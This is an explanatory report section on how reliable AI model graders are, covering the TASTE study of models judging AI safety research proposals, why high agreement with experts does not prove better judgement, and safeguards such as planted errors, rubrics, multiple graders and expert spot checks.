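
#### Safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored them at least two points apart.

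The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for researchers. The team based the human estimate on a score for each proposal from a researcher who had not discussed it with the person whose preference counted as the correct answer. A stricter method, which used only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83% but covered just 50 pairs.

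Those figures apply to clear cases. Before the discussions and the selection, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, so on a typical pair there was hardly any expert consensus for a model to match. The researchers also spent just ten minutes or so on each proposal, including the discussion.

Even the 60% may overstate Fable 5's ability. The team tested 19 models on 92 pairs, and the best of 19 graders guessing independently at random would typically also score about 60%. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and it improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time, which suggests some real skill.

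Baig and colleagues found two reasons for the models' poor results. Swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though they, like the researchers, were instructed not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have been right on only about a quarter of the other 18.

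Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance on these proposals. The lowest model score was about 41%. With so few pairs, a score below 50% can be bad luck, but it can also mean that a model consistently rewards something researchers dislike.

### Why high agreement doesn't prove better judgement

A model that agrees with experts more often than they agree with each other may simply be good at predicting the majority. Suppose three experts judge ten pairs of answers about drug doses. They all agree on four pairs. On each of the other six, two experts prefer the longer answer and one prefers the shorter, and each expert is in the minority twice. A model that always chooses the majority's answer agrees with each expert on eight pairs, while any two experts agree with each other on six.

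Each of the ten pairs of answers allows three comparisons between experts, for 30 in total. The experts agree in 4 × 3 + 6 × 1 = 18 of the 30, or 60%. The model agrees with an individual expert in 4 × 3 + 6 × 2 = 24 of 30 comparisons, or 80%.

Suppose each pair has a correct choice and the experts are right on the four pairs where they all agree. On the other six, the majority may be right, or the expert in the minority may have noticed a dangerous dose in the longer answer.

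| | Agreement with an expert | Correct if the majority is right | Correct if the minority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each expert | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Model | 80% | 100% | 40% |

Agreement figures alone can't show whether the model is better or worse than every expert, because the figures are the same in both cases.

The same effect could explain the result for research reports. With five votes on each of ten pairs and 58% agreement between experts, a grader that always gave the majority's answer would have agreed with individual experts between 72% and 78% of the time, depending on how the votes were divided. GPT-5.5's 68% is below that range, so it doesn't show that the model judges better than the experts.

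Experts and models can also share a bias. In the clinical study, physicians and models agreed most about completeness, where both tended to prefer longer answers. Their agreement could therefore come from rewarding padding rather than from judging completeness well.

Predicting the majority vote is useful to a company that wants to know which answer most doctors would choose, but researchers who want to know which answer is right need evidence other than those votes.

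### What each safeguard fixes

Model graders can be tested on cases with known answers. For each of their 36 tax strategies, Blair-Stanek and colleagues wrote a version with one step changed so that the strategy failed. They then asked models whether the altered strategy was "viable", meaning that it had a reasonable legal basis. None was, but o3 accepted 12 as viable, Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Claude 4 accepted 20. This test doesn't depend on how often tax lawyers agree, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those in real work.

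A detailed rubric makes graders look for the same things. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues removed a single step from a strategy and asked a model to fill it in, o1's grades correlated at 0.89 with a human expert's. The rubric included examples, but the grader also only had to compare the new step with the original, which was much easier than judging a whole strategy. The rubric therefore can't fully explain the high correlation. A rubric also doesn't help graders with a case its writers didn't foresee, such as the missing citation in the Thai exam.

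Using several model graders reduces random errors and dilutes any one model's self-preference. If three graders are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right about 78% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but still only 70% when they all make the same mistakes. But in the clinical study, combining the three models gave a worse ranking than using Gemini or Claude alone. Researchers should at least exclude any grader from the same family as a system being tested.

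Expert spot checks show how far a model grader can be trusted on a particular task. To save time, some teams check only the cases on which two models disagree. In *Whose Safety?*, human reviewers sided with the study's main model in 29 of 34 such cases. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), people sided with a rubric-based grader on 63% of the pairs where it disagreed with another model grader, which was not significantly better than chance. These checks help teams choose between two graders but can't find the mistakes that both make, so experts also need to judge a random sample.

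The sample should cover each kind of judgement, because a grader can have high overall agreement with people but low agreement on one kind. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two model graders each matched about 82% of 320 human labels, but both did worst on the judgement that the human annotators also agreed on least. Researchers should repeat the check when they change the grader or test a new kind of system.

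Researchers should check whether a model grader's mistakes favour one side. Suppose experts divide 100 comparisons evenly between two systems, and the model grader's verdicts differ from theirs on only ten. If all ten of those verdicts favour the same system, it will win 60 to 40 under the model grader, even though the experts found the two systems equally good.
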